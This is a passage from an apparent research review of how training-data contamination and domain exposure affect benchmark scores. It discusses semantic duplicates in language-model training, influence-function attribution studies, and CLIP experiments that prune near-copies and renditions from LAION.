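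This also defeats some standard checks. Suppose an auditor applied the GPT-3 comparison to the model trained on exact copies of half of MuSR. The model scores 87.9 on the exposed items and 87.3 on the others, so removing the exposed half lowers the overall score by 0.3 points. The auditor would conclude that exposure hardly mattered, even though it had raised the scores on both halves by more than 20 points.

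A comparison between original and paraphrased questions would probably miss the gain as well, because a model that can solve unseen mysteries should have little trouble with reworded ones. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* uses models fine-tuned on a benchmark's official training questions as its example of uncontaminated models. This is consistent with defining contamination as exposure to the test items, but shallow generalization comes from training on other questions from the same benchmark.

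Olmo 3 reached 86% to 87% when it trained on worked solutions to the mysteries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which scores 91.6% on MuSR. It reached 81% to 83% when the solutions came from GPT-4.1 mini, which scores 84.0%. This suggests that Olmo 3 learned the teacher model's way of working through this type of puzzle, and that the particular mysteries it trained on mattered less.

Spiesberger and colleagues instead argue that duplication drives the improvement and that similarity of topic is not enough, because similar texts that were not duplicates produced little or no gain. This comparison is very weak for MuSR. The closest texts in Olmo's corpus had a similarity of only about 0.4, and the researchers themselves found nothing resembling a MuSR mystery among them, so the model was in effect trained on unrelated material.

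A better comparison would be to train on freshly generated mysteries that duplicate no test item. The unseen half comes close to this. For those mysteries, all the training material consisted of other mysteries from the same generator, and the score still rose by 20 points. In this report's terms, that is domain exposure, and it closely resembles the practice on the type of task that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied.

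The claim that the gain is limited to the benchmark is also less certain than it appears. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%. Scores on a test that is far too hard for a model can stay flat even if the model's reasoning has improved. ARC-Challenge consists of science questions, so there was little reason to expect practice on logic puzzles to help. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge both problems and call the flat scores weak evidence against transfer. They recommend that developers report, alongside each target benchmark, a control benchmark from the same domain on which the model scores well above chance.

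### A realistic dose?

In those experiments, the extra training data consisted only of duplicates. In a further experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues mixed duplicates into ordinary post-training data at their estimate of the natural rate, 4 in 10,000 for each test item. The estimate comes from MBPP, where about 40% of the texts in the top 0.1% were duplicates (0.4 × 0.001 = 0.0004).

They took 10,000 clean training examples and replaced 500 of them with four semantic duplicates of each of 125 MuSR mysteries. Besides Olmo 3, they trained two of Alibaba's Qwen models, starting each time from the version that had only been pre-trained. After ten passes through the data, accuracy on the other 125 mysteries was as follows:

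| Model | Clean data | With semantic duplicates | With exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

The semantic duplicates added 10 to 11 points, down from 13 to 19 in the earlier draft. In the Qwen models, exact copies helped with unseen mysteries about as much as semantic duplicates did. Olmo 3 showed no gain after five passes. Part of its later gap arose because the model trained on clean data fell from 57.4% to 51.0%.

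These effects are real, but the amount of duplication was probably not natural. The rate of four copies per item came from MBPP, whereas the searched data contained no duplicates of MuSR. With 125 items, four copies of each made one training example in twenty a MuSR mystery, and the model saw each of these examples ten times.

The estimate of 4 in 10,000 looks too high for the corpus as a whole. If it held for each of the 257 tasks in MBPP's test set, their duplicates would make up about a tenth of all the training data, unless many texts duplicated several tasks at once, and that is hard to believe of a general corpus. It would also mean about 140,000 duplicates per task in the roughly 350 million texts searched, while the paper's appendix reports tens to a hundred. The appendix figure may cover only the pairs that the judge examined. Still, the experiment is better read as a test of what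 happens when 5% of post-training data resembles a benchmark.

All of the measured effects come from fine-tuning, although the search found duplicates in both pre-training and post-training data. Duplicates that appear early in pre-training may matter much less. *How Much Can We Forget About Data Contamination?* reports that models forget exact copies, and that this also happened during continued pre-training of an earlier 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. Post-training comes last, so it leaves less time for forgetting. Nobody has yet shown how quickly shallow generalization fades, and a general method for solving a type of puzzle could well last longer than a memorised answer.

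### When is a problem the same problem?

The most debatable part of the study is its definition of a duplicate, which includes problems with different statements but the same underlying algorithm. Such pairs made up 63.2% of the confirmed pairs for CodeForces and 42.9% of those in an MBPP sample. The binary string and the list of numbers are one example. Most people would say that a student who learned to find the largest sum and then noticed that the same method works for 0s and 1s was generalizing.

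The rule that learning the training item must be enough to solve the test item is strict in principle, but in practice a language model judged whether pairs met it by reading the two texts. For MBPP, the judge was instructed to ignore any solutions and compare only the tasks, so a pair could count even if the training text contained a wrong answer. One of the paper's examples matches an MBPP task on the volume of a sphere with a C function that gives the wrong result because it multiplies by 4/3, which C rounds down to 1 when both numbers are integers.

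The fine-tuning experiments also did not test the rule on the kinds of duplicates found in the corpus. They used rewrites of known test items, which were probably much closer to the test than many of the natural duplicates. The experiments did not include CodeForces, so there is no estimate of how the duplicates found for 76% of its problems affected any model's score.

MBPP's tasks include picking the even numbers out of a list and sorting a dictionary by value. Any corpus that teaches Python well will contain such tasks many times over, and deleting them all would be strange, so the 100% figure is less alarming than it sounds. It does mean that we can learn almost nothing from a good MBPP score about how a model handles unfamiliar programming tasks.

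The closest thing to a reply to the Olmo study is *What Should We Remove?* (Xin, 2026), which deals with the same boundary but doesn't cite the study. Xin compared 16 open collections of maths problems for reinforcement learning with six benchmarks. Two reviewers labelled 594 pairs without seeing the similarity scores. They counted a reworded version of the same problem as exposure, but not a problem with the same template and different numbers.

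On this narrower definition, removing everything above a similarity of 0.80 was a poor policy, because 52 of 59 removed items that the reviewers checked were distinct problems. Exact matching made no false matches in the data held back for testing, but it found only 7% of the confirmed exposure. Adding a search for shared word sequences raised that to 30%. A policy that used a language model to decide the doubtful cases found 98%, and about 98% of the pairs it flagged were correct. These percentages cover only pairs that at least one of the searches had already proposed, so they leave out duplicates that every search missed.

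Xin and Spiesberger et al. agree that string matching misses most reworded problems and that similarity scores need a judge, but they differ on what the judge should look for. Xin's rule keeps problems that reuse a test item's template with new numbers, because Xin considers them legitimate practice. The MuSR experiments suggest that this kind of practice can add 20 points to a benchmark score. Xin trained no models, so the study doesn't show how much scores would fall if such problems were removed.

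## Factual recall and reasoning traced to training documents

A model can answer a question correctly because it has seen the answer or because it has learned a method from other questions. To tell these apart, researchers have tried to identify which training documents a model's answers depend on, at first by counting words.

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on problems such as 24 × 18. They counted how often each number occurs in the Pile, the model's training corpus, and defined:

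performance gap = accuracy on the most frequent 10% of numbers − accuracy on the least frequent 10%

With two solved examples in the prompt, the model got 35.9% of multiplications right, and its accuracy was 77.6 points higher for the numbers most common in the training data than for the rarest. It therefore scored at least 77.6% on the most common numbers and at most 22.4% on the rarest, although even the rare ones occurred millions of times. The gap was 89.9 points when frequency was measured by how often a number occurred within five words of the correct product. For addition, the model scored 88.2%, and the gap based on the frequency of single numbers was only 16.8 points.

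Razeghi and colleagues argued that a model that had really learned to multiply would do about equally well on common and rare numbers. They did not claim that frequency caused the gap in accuracy. Common numbers are often small or round, and 20 × 7 is easier than 83 × 7. But difficulty is a less convincing explanation for the gap of more than 20 points between 23 and 24.

Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023) found in *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance* that resemblance to the training data does not generally predict scores. They compared three models' scores on BIG-bench Lite, a varied collection of tests, with several measures of similarity between each test and the training corpus. None of the correlations was statistically significant. Within a test, questions that closely resembled some training document were no easier than the rest. But when they translated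 the same task into different languages, the models did better in languages closer to their mostly English corpus.

One reason is that difficulty varies independently of wording. A model could tell whether a forum post was about bicycles or theoretical computer science but could only guess whether a post was written before or after noon, even though the text in both tasks was about equally similar to the corpus.

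This doesn't contradict the arithmetic result. Similarity to the closest single document is a different measure from the number of relevant documents, and a handful of copies often has little effect on a score. Yauney and colleagues also say they have not disproved the idea. Their strongest correlation, between one model's scores and how far a test's word pairs differed from the corpus, was −0.67. It missed significance only because they set a stricter threshold to allow for many comparisons. Still, their result means that nobody can convert a similarity score directly into an estimate of leakage.

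### Matching questions with answers

Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, counted how often pairs of related phrases, one from a question and one from its answer, occur together in the training corpus. If "capital of Kenya" occurs 1,000 times and "Nairobi" is in the same document 400 of those times, the probability of "Nairobi" given "capital of Kenya" is 0.4. Wang and colleagues calculated this probability for many pairs and measured how closely the ranking of the pairs matched their ranking by the model's own probabilities. They call this rank correlation "distributional memorization".

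Wang and colleagues used the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters and were trained on the Pile. The correlation on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, grew with model size and exceeded 0.35 at its strongest. It was not significant on translation or on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. They concluded that larger models improve at trivia by memorising more and at the other tasks by generalising more.

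The evidence for mathematics is weak because the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the GSM8K problems. Wang and colleagues define generalization as the opposite of memorization, so a model that wrote nonsense would also seem to generalize. The evidence for translation is stronger, since larger models did translate better. To get closer to a causal test, they used the model's gradients (explained below) to estimate the effect of 50 documents per question. The effect was largest for trivia and smallest for translation, but they did not run this check on GSM8K.

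*OLMoTrace* instead takes the model's response and finds the longest runs of words that also occur in the training data. It keeps the most distinctive and displays the documents they come from, in about 4.5 seconds. In one example, OLMo 2 solved a problem from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, and the search found one line of its working in the post-training data. The line was a calculation showing that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10. The model could have learned this from many sources or worked it out, and the tool's developers warn users not to treat the retrieved documents as causes of the response.

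The lack of a match doesn't show independence either, since this search misses reworded copies. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that after a program's variables are renamed, OLMoTrace often fails to rank the true source first for passages longer than about 15 tokens. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used the same method on OLMo 2's answers to moral questions and found little copied text. Of the matching tokens, 86% were in the model's reasoning and about 1% in its decision. But the decision is presumably much shorter than the reasoning, so it would contain few of the matches anyway.

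### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a model's answer would change if its developers had given one training document slightly more weight. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, scaled the method up to language models with as many as 52 billion parameters. For a document *d* and an answer *q*:

influence of *d* on *q* = *g*(*q*) · *H*⁻¹ *g*(*d*)

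The gradient *g*(*d*) lists, for each parameter, how quickly the log-probability of the document rises as that parameter increases, and *g*(*q*) does the same for the answer. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on the document makes the answer more likely. *H*, the Hessian, measures how sharply the model's errors on the whole corpus grow as the parameters move away from their trained values. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the parameter changes that would sharply increase those errors.

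In a model with only two parameters, *g*(*d*) might be (2, 1) and *g*(*q*) might be (1, 3). If *H* resists changes to the first parameter with strength 4 and to the second with strength 1, the document's adjusted effect is (2/4, 1/1), or (0.5, 1), and its influence is 1 × 0.5 + 3 × 1 = 3.5. A negative result would mean the document made the answer less likely.

For a model with 7 billion parameters, *H* has about 49 quintillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. They also need a gradient for every document, so scoring a whole corpus for a single question would take about as much compute as pre-training the model.

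### Facts and procedures

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied influence functions to two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They asked each model 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 math questions. The smaller model did two-step arithmetic, the larger one solved simple equations, and both calculated the slopes of lines. The researchers then ranked 5 million pre-training documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, by their influence on each response.

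For the factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. (The paper describes only two such cases for the smaller model, which would be 5% of 40.)

The documents that did rank highly for mathematics often demonstrated a method. For the slope questions, the top 100 documents included code or a formula for calculating a slope in 16 of 20 cases with the smaller model and in all 20 with the larger. A document that influenced one slope answer also tended to influence the others, even though the questions used different numbers. This pattern was mostly absent among factual questions, and among control questions that looked similar to the mathematical ones but needed no calculation. Ruis and colleagues concluded that the models had learned procedures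 from documents that demonstrate them rather than retrieving stored answers.

The evidence that models rely on procedures when they reason is stronger than the evidence that they don't rely on answers. Answers may be missing from the top-ranked documents only because they weren't in the sample. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, Ruis and colleagues found answers to individual steps outside the top 500 documents, so the models had seen these answers without depending on them much. But for the slope and equation questions, they found such answers for only three steps. There may be more, since they searched only part of the sample, but the lack of highly ranked answers on these two tasks is weak evidence that the models don't rely on them.

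The rest of the corpus might also contain rare documents that matter far more. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely because the documents they did find were so clearly relevant, and they are probably right for subtraction and multiplication of small numbers. However, they chose problem types that the models got right at least 80% of the time, so the result may not extend to harder ones. They also left out the fine-tuning data, even though the fine-tuned versions of the models wrote the answers. The Olmo 3 experiments showed how much a score can rise from practice at that stage.

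### Whether high-ranking documents matter

Ruis and colleagues tested their method by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 examples from DROP, a reading test, then retraining without the 2,000 examples the method ranked most influential. This cut accuracy to 38%, compared with 57% when they removed 2,000 at random. A simpler method that leaves out *H* did nearly as well, cutting accuracy to 43%. The influence scores therefore identified examples that affected accuracy, but the test used fine-tuning data, not pre-training data.

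Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) are more pessimistic. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, they found that influence functions performed poorly in most settings across several fine-tuning tasks. They attribute this to three causes: *H* is approximated, training may not have converged, and a change in parameters doesn't always lead to a matching change in behaviour.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, avoided the sampling problem by compressing the gradients in their influence method, TrackStar. They searched for 5,415 facts across all 365 million passages that an 8-billion-parameter model had trained on. An ordinary keyword search returned a passage stating the fact in its top ten results for 84.5% of the facts, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar. But when they trained the model for one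 more step on each retrieved passage, TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 2.11 points, compared with 0.83 for the keyword search's passages.

The passages that most affect a model's answer to a factual question often don't state the fact. When the question was where Alemayehu Shumye died, TrackStar's top result was about a different Alemayehu, an American professor. The model correctly answered "Addis Ababa", perhaps guessing from the name. Timing may also be part of the reason, since one more statement of a fact the model already knows will barely change its answer.

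This makes the absence of an answer from the top documents weaker evidence of reasoning. Even in Ruis and colleagues' factual set, where the models had to rely on recall, the top documents lacked the answer for 45% to 70% of the questions, though the models got half of those questions wrong.

### Removing documents and retraining

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) directly tested the link between training documents and the facts a model learns. They picked facts, such as the capital of France, that OLMo 2 models had learned during a short stretch of early training. For that fact, they went back to the start of the stretch, replaced every document that mentioned both France and Paris, and trained the model again.

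Accuracy on the chosen facts fell, with little effect on other facts, but it stayed 31 to 67 points above the level reached by always guessing the most common answer. It dropped to that level only when Nadkarni and colleagues replaced every document that mentioned either name, which was 17% to 44% of the data. Co-occurrence therefore helps models learn facts, but counting co-occurrences misses many of the documents that contribute. Earlier training may account for some of the remaining accuracy, because each experiment covered only 150 to 500 training steps.

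In a similar study of arithmetic, *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on web text and synthetic arithmetic that included problems of the form "multiply, then add" but none of the form "add, then multiply". Their main 152-million-parameter model solved all 200 test problems of the missing form, while models trained without the arithmetic solved none. Since no problem of that form was in the training data, this is a clear case of domain exposure leading to transfer, although the transfer held only within the range of numbers used in training.

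The researchers then went back to a point where the model could solve only 17 of the problems and continued training with an eighth of the data removed. The scores are averages of three runs:

| Material removed | Problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 148 |
| Worked examples | 0 |
| Single facts, such as 88 × 2 = 176 | 126 |
| Calculations written as code | 139 |
| Calculations described in words | 144 |

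The model evidently needed worked examples, but these had the same layout as the test. Without them, it may have failed to learn how to lay out an answer, as well as how to calculate it.

The timing of such an experiment matters a great deal, as results for code show. Ruis and colleagues found code over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful documents for mathematics. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) used influence functions on fine-tuning data and also found difficult code examples especially influential for mathematics. Lee and colleagues found that removing code during the arithmetic training made little difference. But when they trained smaller models on code first and arithmetic afterwards, the models solved 130 of the 200 problems, compared with 26 for models that had started with web text.

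Lee and colleagues also tested an attribution method that follows the model's training steps. Over stretches of 100 steps, its predictions of the effect of removing data had rank correlations of 0.86 or more with the results of retraining. Over a full training run of a smaller model, the correlation was about 0.2. When the researchers repeated training on the same data with a different random seed, the two rankings of individual texts by influence were almost unrelated, but the same kinds of material stood out. If this holds for larger models and other methods, Ruis and colleagues' finding about the kind of document that teaches a model about slopes is much more reliable than any claim that a particular web page taught it.

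Factual recall and learned procedures also overlap, because a procedure can depend on remembered facts. Long multiplication, for example, requires the times tables. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) reports that removing certain weight components associated with memorisation harms arithmetic as well as factual recall. This might partly explain why GPT-J could multiply common numbers so much better than rare ones. It may have learned the method but not all of the products.

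## CLIP: near-copies of test images and pictures in the same style

University researchers can afford to train smaller versions of CLIP, OpenAI's 2021 image model, from scratch, so they can build control models that have not seen the test domain. Most studies of language models lack such controls. A group in Tübingen, Germany, trained them for two studies of whether CLIP recognises sketches well only because it had trained on sketches. The group concluded in 2023 that near-copies of the test pictures explained little of CLIP's success, and in 2024 that other pictures in the same style explained most of it.

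CLIP converts pictures and captions into embeddings. Training moves each picture's embedding closer to its own caption's embedding and further from those of other captions. To classify a picture, researchers write a caption for every category, such as "a photo of a violin", and choose the caption whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the picture's. They can therefore test CLIP on any list of categories without further training.

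OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, so the group trained its own CLIP models on LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned pictures from the web. Removing duplicates within the collection left about 200 million pictures and barely changed the results.

The tests are based on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. ImageNet-Sketch contains 50,889 sketches of objects from the same categories, and ImageNet-R contains 30,000 renditions, such as paintings and sculptures. Researchers use both to test whether a model trained on photographs can recognise the same objects in another style. ResNet-101, a conventional network trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million training pictures, scored 77.2% on ImageNet's test photographs but 27.6% on the sketches. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M scored lower on the photographs (62.9%) but much higher on the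 sketches (49.4%). However, LAION contains many sketches, unlike ImageNet.

### How closely LAION resembles the tests

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, began by measuring how closely the training data resembled each test picture. For a test picture *t* and a training set *D*:

nearest-neighbour similarity of *t* = highest cosine similarity between *t* and any picture in *D*

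The embeddings came from another CLIP model. Pictures with similar embeddings tend to share both content and style, so the nearest neighbour of a violin sketch is likely to be another violin sketch.

For 98% of the test sketches, the nearest neighbour in LAION was closer than the one in ImageNet. LAION contained near-copies, such as slightly cropped versions, of 3.1% of the sketches, while ImageNet contained near-copies of 0.04%. But ImageNet's training set contained near-copies of 2.7% of ImageNet's own test photographs, while LAION contained near-copies of only 0.14% of them.

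CLIP correctly classified 35% of the sketches whose nearest neighbour in LAION had a similarity of only about 0.38, and up to 69% of those with a near-copy in LAION. As in the GPT-3 audit, this gap doesn't show how much the copies helped, because clear, typical drawings may be both easier to recognise and more widely copied.

### Retraining without the closest pictures

To measure the effect directly, Mayilvahanan and colleagues pruned LAION until it was no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet was, then retrained CLIP. For each test sketch, they used its similarity to the nearest ImageNet picture as a limit, and they removed every LAION picture that exceeded the limit for any sketch. They call the full set of limits the similarity gap.

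Suppose the ImageNet photograph closest to a test sketch of a violin has a similarity of 0.60 to it. A cropped copy of the sketch, at 0.95, and a different violin drawing, at 0.70, must both be removed. A drawing of a cello at 0.55 can stay, unless it is too similar to another test sketch.

The group also added ImageNet's photographs to the training data, so that the pruned collection would be exactly as close to each test sketch as ImageNet. They repeated the procedure for other tests, with these results:

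| Training data | Pictures removed | ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION and ImageNet | none | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 |
| Pruned for ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 |
| Pruned for ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 |
| Pruned for six tests at once | 12.4 million | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 |

Pruning training images that closely resembled the sketches lowered CLIP's accuracy on the sketches by 5.4 points. Among models trained on ImageNet, accuracy on photographs predicts accuracy on sketches fairly well, and a model that scored 68.3% on photographs would be expected to score about 14% on sketches. The pruned CLIP model scored 44.8% on sketches, about 30 points more. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close resemblance between training and test images was not the main reason for CLIP's performance, and that the size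 and diversity of LAION had helped it learn more general features.

The 5.4-point drop is too large to be noise. Pruning for tests made up of photographs removed fewer than 400,000 pictures each time and moved the sketch score by less than a point. But the drop probably overstates the effect of copies. Pruning removed about 160 pictures for every test sketch, and most of these must have been different drawings of similar things. Losing them would also reduce the model's ability to recognize new sketches.

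The group used a CLIP model to judge which pictures were similar, so they may have missed resemblances that CLIP models don't pick up. They compared its similarity scores with those from a larger model and found a correlation of 0.87 for the sketches, but the larger model was also a CLIP model.

The explanation for the other 30 points has much less support, because it rests on a comparison with models that differ from CLIP in many ways. The pruned data also contained almost 8.9 million pictures whose similarity to a test sketch was at least 90% of the permitted maximum, compared with about 131,000 in ImageNet. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledged that sketches of other animals and objects remained. They did not settle whether CLIP could learn to recognise sketches of dogs from sketches of cats and photographs of dogs. They wrote that removing every sketch would require a nearly perfect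 classifier for a category without clear boundaries.

### Retraining without the style

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) built a classifier to distinguish photographs from renditions. One author sorted 19,000 random LAION pictures into photographs, renditions and ambiguous cases, mainly by texture. A picture that kept its fine texture counted as a photograph, even if it was blurry or edited, while one with flat or simplified texture counted as a rendition. A tattoo on a clearly visible arm counted as ambiguous. Two other authors relabelled 3,000 of the pictures, and the majority label matched the original 93% of the time.

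Mayilvahanan and colleagues then trained one classifier to find photographs and another to find renditions. They set each classifier's confidence threshold so that 98% of the pictures it accepted in a validation sample were correct, a precision of 98%. At these strict thresholds, the classifiers found only 41% of the photographs and 35% of the renditions in the sample. Missing so many is acceptable when assembling a clean training set, because the group could discard suitable pictures and still have enough, but it also means that counts of renditions made this way are minimum estimates.

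By this strict count, at least 6.4% of the data left after the 2023 pruning for six tests were still renditions. That is about 12 million pictures, or three quarters of the renditions the classifiers found in LAION before pruning. At the classifiers' normal settings, the share was 11.8%. Even that may be too low, because 26% of the pictures in the hand-labelled sample of LAION were renditions, while the classifiers at normal settings labelled 13.9% of the whole collection as renditions.

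The group next trained CLIP on 57 million photographs alone. For comparison, it also trained CLIP on the same set with some photographs replaced by an equal number of renditions, and on a random selection from LAION.

The models took five tests made up of photographs and seven made up of renditions. The renditions came from ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and five parts of DomainNet, a separate collection that shows 345 categories of object in styles such as clip art and painting. Because some of these tests contained pictures in the wrong style, the group used its classifiers to clean them. Average accuracy on the cleaned tests was as follows:

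| Training data (57 million pictures) | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 13 million swapped for renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| 16 million swapped for renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random selection from LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Swapping 13 million renditions into the training set more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than a percentage point. On most of the rendition tests, a model trained only on photographs was about 40% as accurate as one trained on the same number of random LAION pictures. This ratio stayed about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million pictures.

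When the group compared accuracy on renditions with accuracy on photographs, the photograph-only model was much closer to conventional ImageNet models than to an ordinary CLIP model. So most of the unexplained 30 points from 2023 seem to have come from renditions that the pruning left in the training data.

### Why the two results are compatible

The group's 2023 experiment removed pictures that closely resembled particular test items, which roughly controlled for item exposure. Its 2024 experiment removed a whole style, which controlled for domain exposure. A model that has never seen anything close to a test sketch of a violin may still have seen thousands of sketches of cellos, chairs and dogs. It can learn from these how a few pencil lines represent a solid object, and from photographs what a violin looks like.

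CLIP can mostly recognise drawings without having trained on near-copies of the test images, but it mostly can't without having trained on any drawings. Mayilvahanan and colleagues present the second study, which removed the whole style, as a direct challenge to the first, which removed only near-copies. The second study overturns the first's explanation for CLIP's remaining success, but not its finding that near-copies contributed at most a few points.

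The 5.4-point drop in the first experiment shouldn't be subtracted from the 23-point gain in the second, because the two experiments used different tests and different amounts of training data. Some of the gain probably also comes from item exposure, since the renditions were taken from LAION before any pruning against the tests and presumably included some near-copies of test pictures.

Most of the 23 points still look like transfer, because the renditions came from all over the web and helped on tests from two separate collections. With Olmo 3's murder mysteries, by contrast, practice raised scores on one benchmark, while scores on the control stayed flat.

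### What photographs alone can teach

The photograph-only model still scored 17.8% on renditions, far above the 0.5% or less expected from guessing on tests with at least 200 categories. Renditions left in the training set by mistake may account for part of this. If 2% of the pictures accepted as photographs were misclassified, the training set contained about a million non-photographs.

An experiment by Mayilvahanan and colleagues gives better evidence that photographs help. They started with different numbers of photographs in the training data and gradually added renditions. Models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on rendition tests, so some of what CLIP learns from photographs carries over to renditions. But adding a few renditions improved accuracy more than adding a much larger number of photographs.

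About 64% of LAION was ambiguous under the strict settings, and the group didn't examine what those pictures contribute. Some combine both styles, such as a photograph with a large cartoon pasted onto it, and could help a model connect the two. This may be one reason the random selection from LAION did almost as well as the mixture with 13 million renditions, even though the classifiers identified only 8% to 14% of LAION as renditions.

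The group also didn't balance the objects shown in each style. Dragons, for example, appear mostly in drawings, so removing renditions removes most of the dragons. A model could then fail on a drawing of a dragon because it never learned what a dragon looks like in any style.

All the CLIP models used the same fairly small architecture, ViT-B/32, and the photograph-only data contained at most 57 million pictures, about a seventh of LAION-400M. Even so, training the study's 28 or so models took around 8,000 A100 GPU-hours. The ratio stayed stable as the data grew from 4 million to 57 million pictures, which is a reason to expect similar results with more data, but it could still change at the scale of commercial models.

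### Sketches of cats and sketches of dogs

*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* took up the question that the 2023 study had left open. The researchers trained small CLIP models on photographs of every object in the test and varied which other pictures they added. They then tested the models on sketches of a fixed set of objects:

| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on the test sketches |
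|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5 |
| Other styles, but no sketches | 30.1 |
| Other styles, and sketches of unrelated objects | 36.9 |
| Other styles, and sketches that include the tested objects | 44.3 |

Adding images in other styles, such as clip art and paintings, but no sketches, raised accuracy by more than 10 points. Adding sketches of unrelated objects raised it by almost 7 more. Together these gains account for about 70% of the difference between the worst and best models, though neither addition included sketches of the tested objects. So sketches of cats, for example, can help a model recognise sketches of dogs. The researchers suggest that this is why accuracy fell so little in 2023, when many sketches of other things remained in the data, but they acknowledge other possible causes.

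However, the effect depends on which objects the sketches show. In another version, the added sketches showed objects that were possible answers in the test but never the correct ones. Accuracy fell to 28.1%, slightly below that of the model trained without sketches. The researchers suspected that the model had learned the false shortcut that a sketch always shows an object it had already seen sketched. The problem disappeared when they used sketches of objects that were not possible answers.

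Transfer also failed almost completely for DomainNet's Quickdraw pictures, which are very crude doodles. One model recognised 50.7% of doodles of objects that appeared as doodles in its training data, but only 1.7% of doodles of other objects. The model processed doodles differently from other pictures internally, so what it had learned about an object from photographs did little to help it recognise a doodle of that object. All these models were trained on about half a million to 10 million pictures, far fewer than in the 2024 study, and the researchers lacked the computing power to repeat the work on LAION.

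*Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tests new combinations of objects instead of new combinations of object and style. Its test pictures contain objects that each appeared in a model's training data, but never all together. CLIP matched these pictures with their captions almost as well as it matched pictures of familiar combinations.

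CLIP's success depended on how often the individual objects had appeared in training. Wiedemer and colleagues summarised these counts with the geometric mean, which for two objects is the square root of the product of their counts. Objects that appeared 10,000 times and 100 times have a geometric mean of 1,000 but an ordinary average of 5,050, because a rare object lowers the geometric mean much more. Accuracy rose with the geometric mean in every CLIP model tested.

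However, some of the "new" combinations may have appeared in the training data. The researchers counted an object as present in a training picture only if the caption mentioned it and an image-recognition program also detected it. A picture of a dog beside a bicycle, captioned "my dog", would not count as showing both. In tests of finding the caption for a given picture, the researchers classified 89% to 98% of the items as new combinations, which seems high for everyday scenes. The result is still evidence of transfer, but the true gap between familiar and new combinations could be larger.

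### Finding unfamiliar pictures without retraining

Training a separate model for every style takes a lot of compute, so some researchers have tried to remove what an existing model has learned about a style. In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP until a small classifier could no longer tell its internal representations of DomainNet pictures from those of random noise. Meanwhile, they continued ordinary training on 595,000 captioned pictures to preserve CLIP's other abilities.

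Accuracy on DomainNet's sketches fell to 45.5%, compared with 57.2% for a model that had only the ordinary extra training. Son and colleagues see their results as consistent with the 2024 study. But accuracy on DomainNet's photographs also fell, from 80.7% to 73.3%, while accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch barely changed, from 31.5% to 30.7%. The model seems to have become worse at recognising DomainNet pictures in general, without losing its ability to recognise sketches. It is therefore a poor substitute for a model that was never trained on sketches.

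Another approach is to divide the test set rather than change the model. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) separates test pictures that a pre-trained model matches well with their labels from those that it matches poorly. This takes little compute, but a poor match doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacked similar training data. The picture could just be difficult, or its label could be wrong, as the paper reports for most pictures with the very lowest match scores.

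*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) tested CLIP and the newer Qwen2.5-VL models on changes of visual style and on kitchen tasks recorded from the cook's point of view. The models handled the style changes well, which the paper attributes to broad coverage in their pre-training data. On the kitchen recordings, the best of them scored 39.7%, compared with 59.8% for a model given standard training on that task. This gap doesn't isolate the effect of pre-training data, because only the higher-scoring model was trained on the task.

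The most encouraging evidence for transfer comes from pictures designed to be unlike anything on the web. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that an older robustness test uses blur, noise and compression, which are all common in LAION, so they created six stranger distortions. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of small, unrelated pictures with matching colours, and another covers it with image patches like stickers. The task was to sort the distorted pictures into 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat and chair.

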